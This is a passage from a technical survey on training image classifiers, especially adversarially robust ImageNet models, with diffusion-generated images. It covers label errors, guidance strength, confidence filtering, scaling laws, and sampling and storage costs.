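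Fan, Chen and colleagues measured how often text-to-image models fail this way in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (CVPR 2024). They tested Stable Diffusion, Google's Imagen and Google's Muse, which generates images as a grid of discrete tokens rather than by standard diffusion. They generated 50 images per ImageNet class with each setting and classified them with a model that is 86.2% accurate on real photographs. Their "recognizability" score is the average F1 score over the classes, which is high only if the classifier recognises most images of a class and rarely puts other images in it. Stable Diffusion scored 0.60 when the prompt was just the class name and guidance was 2. The classifier's own mistakes explain some of the errors, but 0.60 is too low for them to explain most.

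They then trained classifiers only on generated images, tested them on real photographs, and looked for classes whose accuracy started low and hardly improved with more images. The longer preprint, *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023), lists 40 such classes for each generator. Muse's list has 19 dog breeds, including the Norfolk and Norwich terriers, and Stable Diffusion's has six. Imagen's has none, but it contains "monitor", "CRT monitor" and "desktop computer", which can easily appear in the same photograph. Only five classes are on all three lists: night snake, eastern hog-nosed snake, European green lizard, tape player and space bar.

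Which classes fail depends heavily on the generator, so a list of failing classes made for one generator is a poor guide to another. These generators are also text-to-image models that had not been adapted to ImageNet. Ambiguous class names can't cause errors in a class-conditional generator, although it can still get details wrong, such as an animal's ears.

### Ordinary training on generated ImageNet images

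Researchers had tested generated images in ordinary training, with mixed results, before others tried them in adversarial training on ImageNet. In 2019 Ravuri and Vinyals found that adding generated images to real ones lowered accuracy for almost every generator they tried. Two later papers used Stable Diffusion without adapting it and found no improvement on ImageNet's validation photographs.

Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, improved accuracy by fine-tuning the generator. They took Imagen, already trained on a large collection of captioned images, and trained it further on ImageNet's photographs with short class names as prompts. This taught the model what each name refers to in ImageNet. They then generated 1.2 million images, matching the real dataset's class sizes, and added them to the real photographs.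 The accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard mid-sized classifier, rose from 76.39% to 78.17%. Stronger classifiers generally gained less. ResNet-RS-152, for example, gained 0.29 points from a baseline of 82.81%.

There were about 1,200 images per class here, close to the smallest number in the first table, so clean accuracy can improve even with few images per class. External data may have helped, since Imagen was trained on far more than ImageNet. However, an older diffusion model trained only on ImageNet produced similar results. A ResNet-50 trained only on its images reached 63.02%, compared with 64.96% for images from fine-tuned Imagen at 256 pixels and 73.09% for real photographs.

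Adding more generated images eventually lowered accuracy. The next table gives the change in ResNet-50 accuracy from the 76.39% baseline.

| Generated images added | Generated at 256 pixels | Generated at 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | +1.22 | +1.73 |
| 2.4 million | +0.77 | +1.09 |
| 3.6 million | +0.13 | +0.36 |
| 4.8 million | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| 10.8 million | −1.35 | −2.69 |

At 64 pixels, by contrast, accuracy kept rising up to 10.8 million generated images. Azizi and colleagues suggest that small real images contain less information, which leaves more for generated images to add. They also suggest that the fall at higher resolutions may come from bias in the generator. Because this experiment used both 64-pixel images and a large number of classes, it is further evidence that neither is an obstacle in itself.

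The fall may be partly due to how the real and generated images were combined. If training sampled uniformly from the pooled dataset, the share of real images fell from a half to a tenth as the generated set grew. The CIFAR recipe keeps this share fixed, so a larger generated set doesn't displace real images. Generators have also improved, with LightningDiT reaching an FID of 1.35 at 256 pixels, compared with 1.76 for fine-tuned Imagen, so with a newer generator the fall might begin only at a larger generated set.

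Fan and colleagues studied the same three text-to-image models without fine-tuning them. They trained vision transformers on between 125,000 and 64 million generated images, with no real images in the mixture, and fitted a power law to the loss on real validation photographs:

$$L \;\propto\; D^{-k}$$

Here D is the number of training images and k measures how quickly the loss falls as D grows. The law held for up to about 4 million images, after which the curve flattened. With a larger transformer, the curve flattened at about 8 million. Real photographs had a clearly higher k than any generated set, and Fan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to concepts the generators can't produce.

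According to the preprint, generated images are most useful when real ones are scarce, for example when there are fewer than about 500,000 ImageNet photographs. That figure may come from its results on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set much like ImageNet's own. A classifier trained on 500,000 real photographs scored 55.7%, slightly more than the 54.8% from 32 million Stable Diffusion images. By that threshold, TinyImageNet's 100,000 photographs are scarce, but ImageNet's 1.28 million are not.

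The threshold comes from comparing generated images with real ones, but adversarial training uses both. Azizi and colleagues gained accuracy by adding generated images to all 1.28 million photographs, well above the threshold. Fan and colleagues tested mixtures when training CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. With 1 million captions, accuracy on ImageNet was 3.8% with real images alone and 9.4% with both kinds. With 371 million captions, it was 66.8% with real images alone and 66.6% with both. The benefit of mixing also shrank as real data grew, but it lasted far beyond half a million images.

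Part of the shortfall may come from style rather than wrong labels. On ImageNet-R, a test set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, classifiers trained on 64 million Stable Diffusion images scored 69.3%, while those trained on ImageNet's real photographs scored 42.2%. The generated images clearly contained a lot of information about the classes, but they weren't close enough to ImageNet's photographs. Fine-tuning the generator addresses both the style mismatch and the wrong labels.

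### Choosing the guidance strength

Guidance can reduce label errors, but it also makes the images less varied. At each sampling step, the network estimates the clean picture once with the class or prompt and once without it. The sampler then exaggerates the difference by a factor w:

$$D_w(x)=D(x)+w\,\big(D(x\mid c)-D(x)\big)$$

At w = 1 this is the ordinary conditional estimate, with no guidance. Larger values push the picture towards features that distinguish the requested class. The table shows Fan and colleagues' results with 1.3 million Stable Diffusion images at each setting. Diversity is the spread of a classifier's internal features within each class, and accuracy is for a classifier trained only on the generated images.

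| Guidance w | Recognizability | Diversity | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.484 | 0.800 | 54.66% |
| 2 | 0.573 | 0.757 | 55.04% |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.675 | 51.13% |
| 7.5 | 0.725 | 0.632 | 40.38% |
| 10 | 0.730 | 0.621 | 33.59% |

A guidance scale of 7.5 is usual for making attractive pictures with Stable Diffusion, but accuracy was almost 15 points lower at 7.5 than at 2. Raising guidance above 4 made the labels only slightly more reliable, while accuracy fell steeply.

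The best guidance value depends on how much variety the prompts provide. The prompts in this table combined the class name with a machine-written caption of a real training photograph, such as "Tench, a man holding a fish". With class names alone, the best value was 1.5 and accuracy was lower, at 48.10%. A class-conditional generator receives only a class number, so it probably needs even less guidance. Azizi and colleagues prompted fine-tuned Imagen with fixed class names and found that 1.25 worked best.

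They chose it by generating 1.2 million images at each of several values, training a ResNet-50 on each set alone, and testing it on real photographs. For adversarial training, a reasonable procedure is to generate equal sets at 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2, combine each with the real images in the usual proportion, and adversarially train the same classifier on each mix. The choice should be based on robust accuracy on held-out training photographs, because the setting with the best clean accuracy may not be the most robust.

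### Filtering by a classifier's confidence

An ordinary classifier can also filter out images with wrong labels. Wang and colleagues used a WideResNet-28-10 trained without attacks to cut 5 million CIFAR images down to 1 million. They scored every image by the classifier's confidence and kept the top 20% of each class, which left 100,000 of 500,000 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 of 50,000 for CIFAR-100.

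Images should be ranked within each class, because a single threshold for the whole dataset would keep nearly all the images of easy classes and few of the difficult ones. The score should be the confidence in the requested class. Scoring by the highest confidence in any class would let through a clear picture of the wrong breed. Wang and colleagues don't specify which score they used for class-conditional images.

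The CIFAR-10 results don't show that filtering helped. With the same network and training settings, the filtered set of 1 million images gave 63.35% robust accuracy, while 5 million unfiltered images gave 64.05%. Both sets required generating 5 million images, so keeping them all was the better use of the samples. Filtering may have had few wrong labels to remove, since CIFAR-10's classes are easy to tell apart.

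Datasets with many similar classes have more wrong labels to remove, but the classifier used to filter out those labels is also less reliable on such datasets. The filtering classifier was 96.15% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 80.47% on CIFAR-100. A standard ResNet-50 reaches about 76% on ImageNet.

Suppose the generator draws the right breed 80% of the time and a similar breed 20% of the time, and the filter keeps an image only if the classifier agrees with its label. If the classifier tells the two breeds apart with 95% accuracy, filtering reduces the share of wrong labels from 20% to 1.3% and discards only 5% of the correctly labelled images. With 60% accuracy, filtering reduces the share only to 14% and discards 40% of the correctly labelled images. Real results could be worse, because a generator and a classifier trained on the same few photographs are likely to confuse the same breeds.

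A confidence filter also tends to keep typical, easy images. Wang and colleagues think that generated images help partly because some are difficult to classify under attack, and a strict filter removes many of those. A looser filter would discard only images that the classifier confidently assigns to another class. A stronger classifier would make fewer mistakes, but if it was trained on photographs from outside the dataset, using it brings external data into the training set.

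Generated images have also helped certifiably robust networks, which come with a mathematical guarantee that small attacks can't change certain answers. Many of these networks limit how fast their outputs can change. If the vector of class scores can move at most K times as far as the input, then no ℓ2 attack of size ε can change the answer as long as the top score leads every other score by more than √2·K·ε. With more classes, the top score has to lead more scores by this margin. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with such a guarantee.

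*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that EDM images raised certified accuracy for four models, covering ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. According to a survey, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), the gains reach 8 points in some cases, and each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points. Hu and colleagues also trained certifiably robust networks with generated images in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), and *LipNeXt* (2026) reused their data. As the LipNeXt networks grew, their clean accuracy rose but their certified accuracy fell, and the generated images were meant to correct that fall.

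Evidence of a gain with many classes is harder to find. *LipNeXt* lists LiResNet, an earlier network by Hu and colleagues, at 40.9% clean accuracy on TinyImageNet and 26.2% certified accuracy at the smallest of three budgets. Those figures come from training without generated images, so they can serve only as a baseline for measuring any gain from adding them.

### Giving more images to weak classes

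Wang and colleagues generated the same number of images for every class, and Azizi and colleagues copied ImageNet's proportions. One could instead generate more images for the classes that the classifier gets wrong most often. This helps only if those classes improve with more images, and the results of Fan and colleagues suggest that some don't. With Stable Diffusion images, performance on "ox" and "station wagon" was poor at first but improved steadily as the dataset grew, while performance on "tiger cat" and "vine snake" remained poor.

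Recognizability was the best predictor of which classes would improve. If the generator draws the wrong species of snake, for example, adding more of its images doesn't teach a classifier to recognize the right one. The variety of a class's images and its FID had almost no correlation with improvement, although Fan and colleagues caution that variety is harder to measure within a single class.

Their power law gives a rule for dividing the budget. If class c has a loss of L_c with D_c images, and the loss falls as D_c to the power −k_c, one more image reduces the loss by about k_c·L_c/D_c. The total loss is lowest when this reduction is the same for every class, which gives

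$$D_c \;\propto\; k_c\,L_c$$

A class with a loss of 2 and a k of 0.05 should therefore get only a quarter as many images as a class with a loss of 1 and a k of 0.4, because extra images hardly help the weaker class. The rule assumes that images of one class don't affect another, which is doubtful for similar breeds. It also relies on a power law that Fan and colleagues measured in ordinary training, without attacks. The rule is an unproven starting point for an experiment.

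To apply it:

1. Hold back enough real training photographs to measure each class. The 1,024 that Wang and colleagues hold back would provide about five per TinyImageNet class and one per ImageNet class. Fifty per class would take 10% of TinyImageNet's training set and 4% of ImageNet's.
2. Train two short runs, the second with twice as many generated images per class, and measure each class's loss under attack. The ratio of the two losses is 2 to the power k.
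3. Pool the estimates for related classes, such as all terriers. With 50 photographs, the accuracy of a single class has a standard error of up to seven points, and its loss is noisy too.
4. Divide the remaining budget in proportion to k·L, but keep the share of each class in the training batches unchanged. The extra images then add variety without making the classifier predict the weak classes more often.

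For classes where k is close to zero, the money is better spent on improving the generator's output, by fine-tuning it on the target photographs or using more precise prompts. If neither helps, the classifier can train on only real photographs for those classes.

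## How many images to generate and what they cost

Wang and colleagues generated up to 50 million images for CIFAR-10, 1,000 for every real one. The same ratio on ImageNet would take about 1.28 billion. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* used 4 million, about three for every real photograph, and robust accuracy still rose by three to five points. Whether generating more is worthwhile depends on the cost of an image and on how much more a classifier gains from a new image than from seeing an old one again.

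### The cost of one image

For a set of D images, the GPU time T and the disk space S are

$$T = \frac{D}{q}\,\big(K\,t_{\text{net}} + t_{\text{dec}}\big), \qquad S = D\,b$$

K is the number of times the sampler evaluates the diffusion network for each image, and t_net is the time for one evaluation. t_dec is the decoding time, which applies only to latent diffusion. q is the share of images kept after filtering, which was 0.2 for Wang and colleagues' filtered CIFAR sets, and b is the number of bytes per stored image.

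Network evaluations take nearly all of the sampling time, so Karras and colleagues compare samplers only by K, the number of evaluations per image. Their EDM sampler follows a curve from noise to an image. It evaluates the network twice per step and moves in the average of the directions at the start and end of the step. With the second evaluation, the error per step shrinks with the cube of the step size instead of the square. The last step needs only one evaluation, so n steps take 2n − 1 evaluations.

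The table applies this to the step counts that Wang and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Pixels per image | Steps | Evaluations per image | Uncompressed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 20 | 39 | 3 kB |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 25 | 49 | 3 kB |
| TinyImageNet | 4,096 | 40 | 79 | 12 kB |

A convolutional network does roughly the same work at every pixel, so doubling an image's width and height quadruples the compute for each evaluation. A TinyImageNet image also needs twice as many evaluations as a CIFAR-10 image, so generating it with a network of the same design takes about eight times as much compute. An image 256 pixels wide has 64 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, and at 79 evaluations it would take about 130 times as much compute. The real increase is usually larger, because bigger images need bigger networks. Compute for attention layers grows even faster, since they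 compare every position with every other. Attention between all pixels would take 4,096 times as many comparisons at 256 pixels wide as at 32.

Latent diffusion avoids most of this growth. LightningDiT's transformer handles one position per block of 16 × 16 pixels, so it handles fewer positions than a CIFAR image has pixels. Compute falls by more than the 24-fold reduction in the number of values, because a transformer's compute depends mainly on the number of positions and hardly at all on how many values each one holds. The decoder runs once per image, which adds little compute unless K is very small.

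### A budget for ImageNet

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models* doesn't report how many sampling steps its 4 million images took or how long they took to generate, but we can roughly estimate the sampling speed from the classifier training speed it reports.

1. An ImageNet epoch took about 20 minutes on four H100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. That is 4,800 GPU-seconds for 1.28 million images.
2. Bartoldson and colleagues count the cost of adversarial training in forward passes of the classifier. Each attack step costs two, the clean prediction that the attack needs costs one, and the TRADES loss and weight update cost six. A ten-step attack therefore takes 27 passes per image. The ImageNet runs used three steps, which makes 13, so each H100 did the equivalent of about 3,500 forward passes per second.
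3. The largest LightningDiT has 28 layers of width 1,152 and works on 256 positions. ViT-B/16, one of the two classifiers, has 12 layers of width 768 and works on 197. One LightningDiT evaluation therefore takes about 6.8 times as much arithmetic as one classifier pass, and an H100 working at the same efficiency could do about 500 per second.

Guidance doubles the number of evaluations. With 250 steps and guidance throughout, an image takes 500 evaluations and an H100 produces one image per second. With 50 steps and no guidance, it produces ten images per second. The table gives the cost at both speeds, excluding decoding and filtering. The middle row shows the largest set that a 100-epoch training run could use, assuming that 70% of each batch is generated.

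| Images | GPU-hours at 500 evaluations | GPU-hours at 50 evaluations | Raw pixels | Latent codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 1,100 | 110 | 0.8 TB | 0.07 TB |
| 90 million | 25,000 | 2,500 | 18 TB | 1.5 TB |
| 1.28 billion | 356,000 | 35,600 | 252 TB | 21 TB |

The GPU-hour estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Sampling involves no attacks or weight updates, so it may use the GPU more efficiently than training does. The 20 minutes may also include time spent loading data. Anyone planning a large set should test the generator's speed on a thousand images first, which takes minutes.

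The storage figures are more certain. At one byte per value, a 256-pixel colour image takes about 197 kB, while its latent code takes a twelfth of that at two bytes per value. But the training attack changes pixels, so storing only the codes means running the decoder every time the classifier uses an image. JPEG compression is simpler and saves a lot of space. It loses some detail, but ImageNet's photographs are JPEG files too.

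### Sampling compared with training

A 100-epoch ImageNet run takes about 133 GPU-hours, at 20 minutes per epoch on four GPUs. Generating 4 million images with 50 evaluations per image takes slightly less GPU time than one such run, while using 500 evaluations per image takes as much as eight runs.

However, several training runs can share the same images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models* trained two kinds of network on its generated ImageNet images, each with and without an additional loss, and reports three runs of each combination. If all 12 runs used the same images, sampling added about 9 GPU-hours per run at the faster setting and 93 at the slower one. The whole project, including the CIFAR experiments, took an estimated 6,000 GPU-hours.

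With 1.28 billion images, sharing them would hardly help. If 80% of each batch were generated, a classifier could train on each one once in 1,250 epochs, which would take about 1,700 GPU-hours. Sampling the images would take between 20 and 200 times as many GPU-hours.

Generating one image takes as much compute as training on it about 260 times at the higher-compute sampling setting, and about 26 times at the lower-compute setting. Sampling takes more compute than training if the classifiers, across all their runs, use each generated image fewer times than that. A 100-epoch run with 4 million images uses each one about 22 times.

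These ImageNet runs are also short because they start from pretrained networks and use a three-step attack. On the same hardware, a CIFAR epoch took about two minutes, so the 2,400 epochs of the longest CIFAR-10 runs come to 320 GPU-hours, more than twice as many as an ImageNet run. Training a large ImageNet classifier from random weights, with a ten-step attack and many more epochs, would increase the compute used for training relative to generating images.

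### When more images stop helping

The gain from a larger set of generated images depends on how long the classifier trains. Wang and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 classifier for 400 epochs on sets of different sizes. Generated images made up 70% of each batch, so each run drew 14 million of them. The middle column shows how many times each generated image was drawn on average.

| Generated images | Average uses of each image | Best robust accuracy |
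|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.35% |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 64.05% |
| 10 million | 1.4 | 64.19% |
| 20 million | 0.7 | 64.27% |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 64.53% |

Making the set 50 times larger than 1 million added only 1.18 points. Most of that came by 10 million images, when the classifier was already seeing few repeats. The later gains are small enough to be partly noise, since repeated runs varied by about 0.12 points. (The 1-million set is also the only filtered one, which slightly blurs the comparison.)

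Longer training made a much bigger difference. With 20 million images and a larger batch, robust accuracy was 63.69% after 400 epochs, 65.66% after 800, 67.14% after 1,600 and 67.31% after 2,400. Without generated images, robust overfitting rules out such long runs. On CIFAR-10, a large generated set therefore helps mainly by allowing longer training, and tens of millions of images are of little use without the compute for the extra epochs.

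If repetition matters as much on ImageNet, the 4-million-image set, with each image used 22 times, falls between the first two rows. Replacing it with 90 million images, so that hardly any repeat, would then add one to two points and take 2,500 to 25,000 GPU-hours. A run of that length would not use any images beyond 90 million.

CIFAR-10 may be a poor guide here, because the ImageNet runs start from pretrained networks and cover a hundred times as many classes. Training on random subsets of 1 million and 2 million images can test whether more images would help before any are generated, and each subset requires only one training run and no sampling. If robust accuracy is still rising between 2 million and 4 million images, a larger set is likely to help.

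### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on the size of the classifier, the number of generated images and their quality. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, using nearly every image only once. The images came from three kinds of generator at various numbers of steps, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. One of the formulas they fitted to the loss under attack can be written as

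$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger classifier reduces the first term and more images reduce the second. Only better images reduce the third, which falls from 0.56 at an FID of 1.76 to 0.48 at a hypothetical FID of zero.

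Training a classifier of size N on D images took about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations. For a given amount of compute, the formula gives the lowest loss when N grows as compute to the power 0.48 and D as compute to the power 0.52. With ten times the compute, the classifier and the image set should therefore each be about three times as large. When the images came from only five sampling steps, a simpler fit gave exponents of 0.73 for N and 0.27 for D, because adding poor images helps less than enlarging the network.

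The fits predicted results on CIFAR-10 well. They implied that Wang and colleagues' largest classifier was too big for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network less than a third the size, with 79 million parameters, on more images, and robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points. They trained their record model on 500 million samples, mostly from three generated sets of 100 million images each, and the model went through each set 1.5 to 2 times.

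None of this sets a budget for ImageNet, because Bartoldson and colleagues fitted every constant to WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and left vision transformers on ImageNet to future work. Even the 7,822 depends on the image size. It is the product of 27 forward passes, two operations for each use of a weight, and the number of image positions where the network applies each weight, which averages about 145. At 224 pixels, the same WideResNet would apply each weight at 49 times as many positions.

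The compute in these laws also covers only training. If generating an image takes s operations and training on it takes k for each parameter, the full cost is

$$C = (kN + s)\,D$$

For ImageNet at 500 evaluations per image, s is about 260 times kN. Enlarging the classifier would barely raise total compute, while generating each new image would take a lot of it. The best plan would be to train a larger classifier on fewer images and use each image many times. The CIFAR-10 laws can't be used to work out how many times, because nearly all the runs behind them used each image once.

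### Cheaper images

The simplest way to reduce the compute needed to generate images is to take fewer sampling steps. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, going from 20 steps to 15 cut the network evaluations from 39 to 29 and lowered robust accuracy by 0.11 points, which is within the noise. Using ten steps lowered accuracy by only half a point, but using five lowered it far more.

Image quality drops sharply between seven and six sampling steps. Bartoldson and colleagues measured an FID of 6.79 at seven steps and 14.26 at six. The safe number of steps for LightningDiT may be quite different, since it uses another network and works on latent codes. Finding that number would take a similar test, with a few hundred thousand images at each setting.

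Few-step generators reduce the number of sampling steps further. A consistency model, for example, learns to turn noise into a finished image in a single evaluation, usually by imitating a slower diffusion model. However, errors can build up. *Improved Diffusion-Based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind the CIFAR recipe) traces this problem to a mismatch between training and sampling. A diffusion network is trained on real images with noise added, but during sampling it processes its own earlier output, so errors from each step carry into the next.

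They prove that the usual training objective can make the error of a step very small only if the noisy images follow a Gaussian distribution or the step itself is tiny. Samplers with few steps take large ones, so this problem affects them most. Consistency models have a similar mismatch in training. They propose training the generator adversarially, by adding small worst-case changes to its noisy inputs so that it becomes robust to its own errors. They tested this on image generation, including ImageNet at 64 pixels, but didn't train robust classifiers on the generated images.

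StyleGAN2, an older generator, also makes an image in a single evaluation. Its images improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, though by less than DDPM's did. Distilled diffusion models may do better than StyleGAN2, but they could still lose variety or generate the wrong class more often, and FID might not detect either problem.

A one-step generator could save enough compute to justify a test. One as large as LightningDiT would need about 2 GPU-hours for 4 million images and 700 for 1.28 billion, plus decoding, which would probably take longer than the transformer. It could also generate images during training, which would avoid the need to store them. One generator evaluation takes about half as much compute as a training step on the same image, so generating fresh images for every batch would increase a run's compute by roughly half, before decoding.

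Another option is to generate images at 64 pixels and enlarge them. Interpolation takes little compute but adds no detail, so the generated images would look blurred beside the real ones. That may matter less in adversarial training than in ordinary training, because robust classifiers depend more on coarse structure and less on fine texture. The blur would still hurt accuracy on classes that differ only in small features, such as terrier breeds distinguished by their ears. A second diffusion model could add the missing detail, but it would require more evaluations and might draw the wrong breed. None of the adversarial training papers discussed here tried either way of enlarging images on ImageNet.

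Reusing released images takes no GPU time for sampling, and these images have the best record in adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models* reused Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 sets of 1 million, 20 million and 50 million images, and Wu and colleagues also used images from Wang's group. Sharing a set makes comparisons between training methods fairer, but it also exposes every classifier to the same wrong labels, gaps in variety and possible leaks of test images. Licences can also restrict reuse. The CIFAR-10 EDM model is for non-commercial use only, while LightningDiT's licence allows commercial use. A shared ImageNet set of 4 million images would fit on a single disk and save each later group between 110 and 1,100 GPU-hours.

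## Training on real and generated images at ImageNet resolution

In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, 4 million images generated with LightningDiT raised the robust accuracy of two ImageNet classifiers, one by 4.94 points and the other by 3.26. Both classifiers started from a model already trained on more than a billion web photographs, which makes it harder to say how much of the result is due to the generated images.

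### The procedure

Huang and colleagues mainly follow the CIFAR recipe of Wang and colleagues, but with a different generator, pretrained classifiers and a shorter training attack.

1. Generate 4 million images of ImageNet's classes at 256 × 256 pixels with LightningDiT, which takes roughly 110 to 1,100 GPU-hours.
2. Load published DINOv3 weights into the classifier. DINOv3 is Meta's successor to DINOv2 and, like it, learns from photographs without labels, so the classifier also needs a new output layer for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One classifier is ViT-B/16, a transformer that cuts the picture into patches 16 pixels wide. The other is ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network of about the same size.
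3. Mix real photographs and generated images in training, with inputs of 224 × 224 pixels.
4. Train all the weights for 100 epochs with TRADES at β = 10, using three attack steps and ε = 4/255. The optimiser is Lion, which uses only the sign of a running average of the gradients.
5. Test with AutoAttack at the same ε and input size.

The attack takes three steps rather than the ten in the CIFAR recipe, but the budget is also half as large. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) used only two steps at this budget, with a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically. Its best network still reached 56.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, so a short training attack doesn't rule out a high score.

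Huang and colleagues don't state the share of generated images in an ImageNet batch or the number of images in an epoch. If they kept Wang and colleagues' conventions, an epoch had 1.28 million images, 70% or 80% of them generated.

The training time of 20 minutes per epoch on four H100s supports an epoch size of 1.28 million images. At that size, each GPU would perform about 120 trillion operations per second, roughly an eighth of an H100's peak at 16-bit precision. If an epoch covered all 5.28 million real and generated images, the rate would be about 500 trillion, or half the peak, which would be unusually high for a network this small.

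The share of generated images determines how often the classifier is trained on each photograph. A 100-epoch run uses each photograph about 30 times when 70% of the images are generated and 20 times when 80% are, compared with 100 times when none are. Testing more than one share would therefore be useful when repeating the experiment. The choice between 70% and 80% hardly mattered on CIFAR-10, but its real images are far fewer and less varied than ImageNet's.

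### Robust accuracy with and without generated images

The table shows both classifiers' accuracy under attack. The ℓ∞ column reports results on the standard test, and the ℓ2 column, on a type of attack that neither classifier was trained against.

| Classifier | Training images | ℓ∞ robust accuracy | ℓ2 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Real | 49.40% | 40.01% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Real and generated | 54.34% | 43.54% |
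| ViT-B/16 | Real | 51.62% | 53.26% |
| ViT-B/16 | Real and generated | 54.88% | 50.75% |

ViT-B/16 trained with generated images had a clean accuracy of 74.67%. Huang and colleagues ran their main experiments three times. In their CIFAR-10 tests with 1 million generated images, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.21 points across repeated runs. Unless ImageNet runs vary far more, chance variation can't explain ℓ∞ gains of three to five points.

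These gains are much larger than the 0.86 points that Gowal and colleagues obtained on ImageNet in 2021. The next table compares these gains with the results on smaller datasets. The last column gives the share of robust errors that the generated images removed, to account for the different starting scores. The TinyImageNet row uses the generator trained only on TinyImageNet, and the CIFAR-100 baseline comes from a slightly deeper network.

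| Dataset and classifier | Without generated images | With generated images | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 54.37% | 63.35% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 28.86% | 35.65% | 10% |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 21.56% | 23.40% | 2% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 49.40% | 54.34% | 10% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 51.62% | 54.88% | 7% |

By this measure, ConvNeXt-B benefited about as much as the CIFAR-100 classifier did, with about three generated images per photograph instead of 20. The comparison is rough because the smaller datasets use ε = 8/255. Still, the gain makes it unlikely that ImageNet's number of classes or image size prevents generated images from helping much. TinyImageNet now looks like the exception, so a poor generator is a more likely explanation for its result.

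Generated images help ordinary training much less than robust training. In Azizi and colleagues' tests, a similar number of generated images at 256 pixels barely changed a ResNet-50's clean accuracy. One reason for the difference is that LightningDiT is a better generator than theirs. Another may be the sample complexity gap, since ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs may be nearly enough for an ordinary classifier but too few for a robust one.

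### A stronger baseline from photographs alone

The size of a gain also depends on the baseline, and the ConvNeXt-B baseline is weak. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on ImageNet's photographs alone, with the same ε and input size. Their ConvNeXt-T has about a third as many parameters as ConvNeXt-B but reached 48.6%, less than a point below the ConvNeXt-B baseline's 49.40%. Their large networks reached up to 56.3%, higher than either classifier that Huang and colleagues trained with generated images.

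Singh and colleagues improved their training in stages. The table shows robust accuracy after each change, and each row includes the changes in the rows above it. The perturbation budgets are 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 2 in ℓ2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. ViT-S is a smaller version of ViT-B.

| Training | ConvNeXt-T, ℓ∞ | ConvNeXt-T, ℓ2 | ViT-S, ℓ∞ | ViT-S, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 28.9% | 31.8% | 35.5% |
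| Start from an ordinary ImageNet classifier | 41.6% | 42.4% | 39.1% | 34.5% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 38.1% | 39.2% | 37.3% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 38.0% | 44.0% | 37.5% |

Heavy augmentation here means randomly editing colour and shape, blending two pictures, and blanking out rectangles, none of which needs a generator. It raised ConvNeXt-T's ℓ∞ accuracy by 4.9 points, almost exactly as much as ConvNeXt-B gained from 4 million generated images. Both methods make the training pictures more varied, so a classifier that already trains with heavy augmentation may gain less from generated images.

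Augmentation is less likely to substitute for generated images with ViT-B/16, because it added only 0.1 points to ViT-S. But longer training added 4.8 points, and Huang and colleagues trained for only 100 epochs. A fair test would be to train both networks for 300 epochs with heavy augmentation, once with generated images and once without. Generated images might still add several points, since on CIFAR-10 they reduced robust overfitting and so made long runs worthwhile.

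### Attacks of a different kind

Under ℓ2 attacks, ConvNeXt-B gained 3.53 points from the generated images, while ViT-B/16 lost 2.51. The generated images made ViT-B/16 more resistant to the attack used in training but less resistant to ℓ2 attacks.

Training against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks doesn't automatically protect a classifier against the other kind. A 224-pixel colour image has 150,528 values. If an ℓ∞ attacker moves each by 4/255, the change has a Euclidean length of about 6.1. An ℓ2 attacker limited to a length of 2 must make a smaller change overall, but can concentrate it in a few values, for instance by moving four of them from 0 to 1. ℓ∞ training doesn't include such large changes to individual values.

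Singh and colleagues also found that augmentation can improve accuracy against one attack while reducing it against another. Heavy augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's ℓ∞ accuracy by 4.9 points but lowered its ℓ2 accuracy by 4.3. The first layer of a standard ConvNeXt cuts the image into separate blocks 4 pixels wide. When Singh and colleagues replaced this layer with two small convolutions whose windows overlap, the same augmentation raised both scores by more than five points.

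ViT-B/16 also begins by splitting the image into separate patches, so its first layer may have contributed to the drop in ℓ2 accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation, because ConvNeXt-B begins in a similar way and its ℓ2 accuracy rose. Changing the first layer is still worth trying, because it adds very little compute. In the longest runs, it raised ViT-S's ℓ2 accuracy from 37.5% to 50.4% and its ℓ∞ accuracy from 44.0% to 48.1%.

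If resistance to ℓ2 attacks matters most, the best choice among Huang and colleagues' four classifiers is ViT-B/16 trained on photographs alone.
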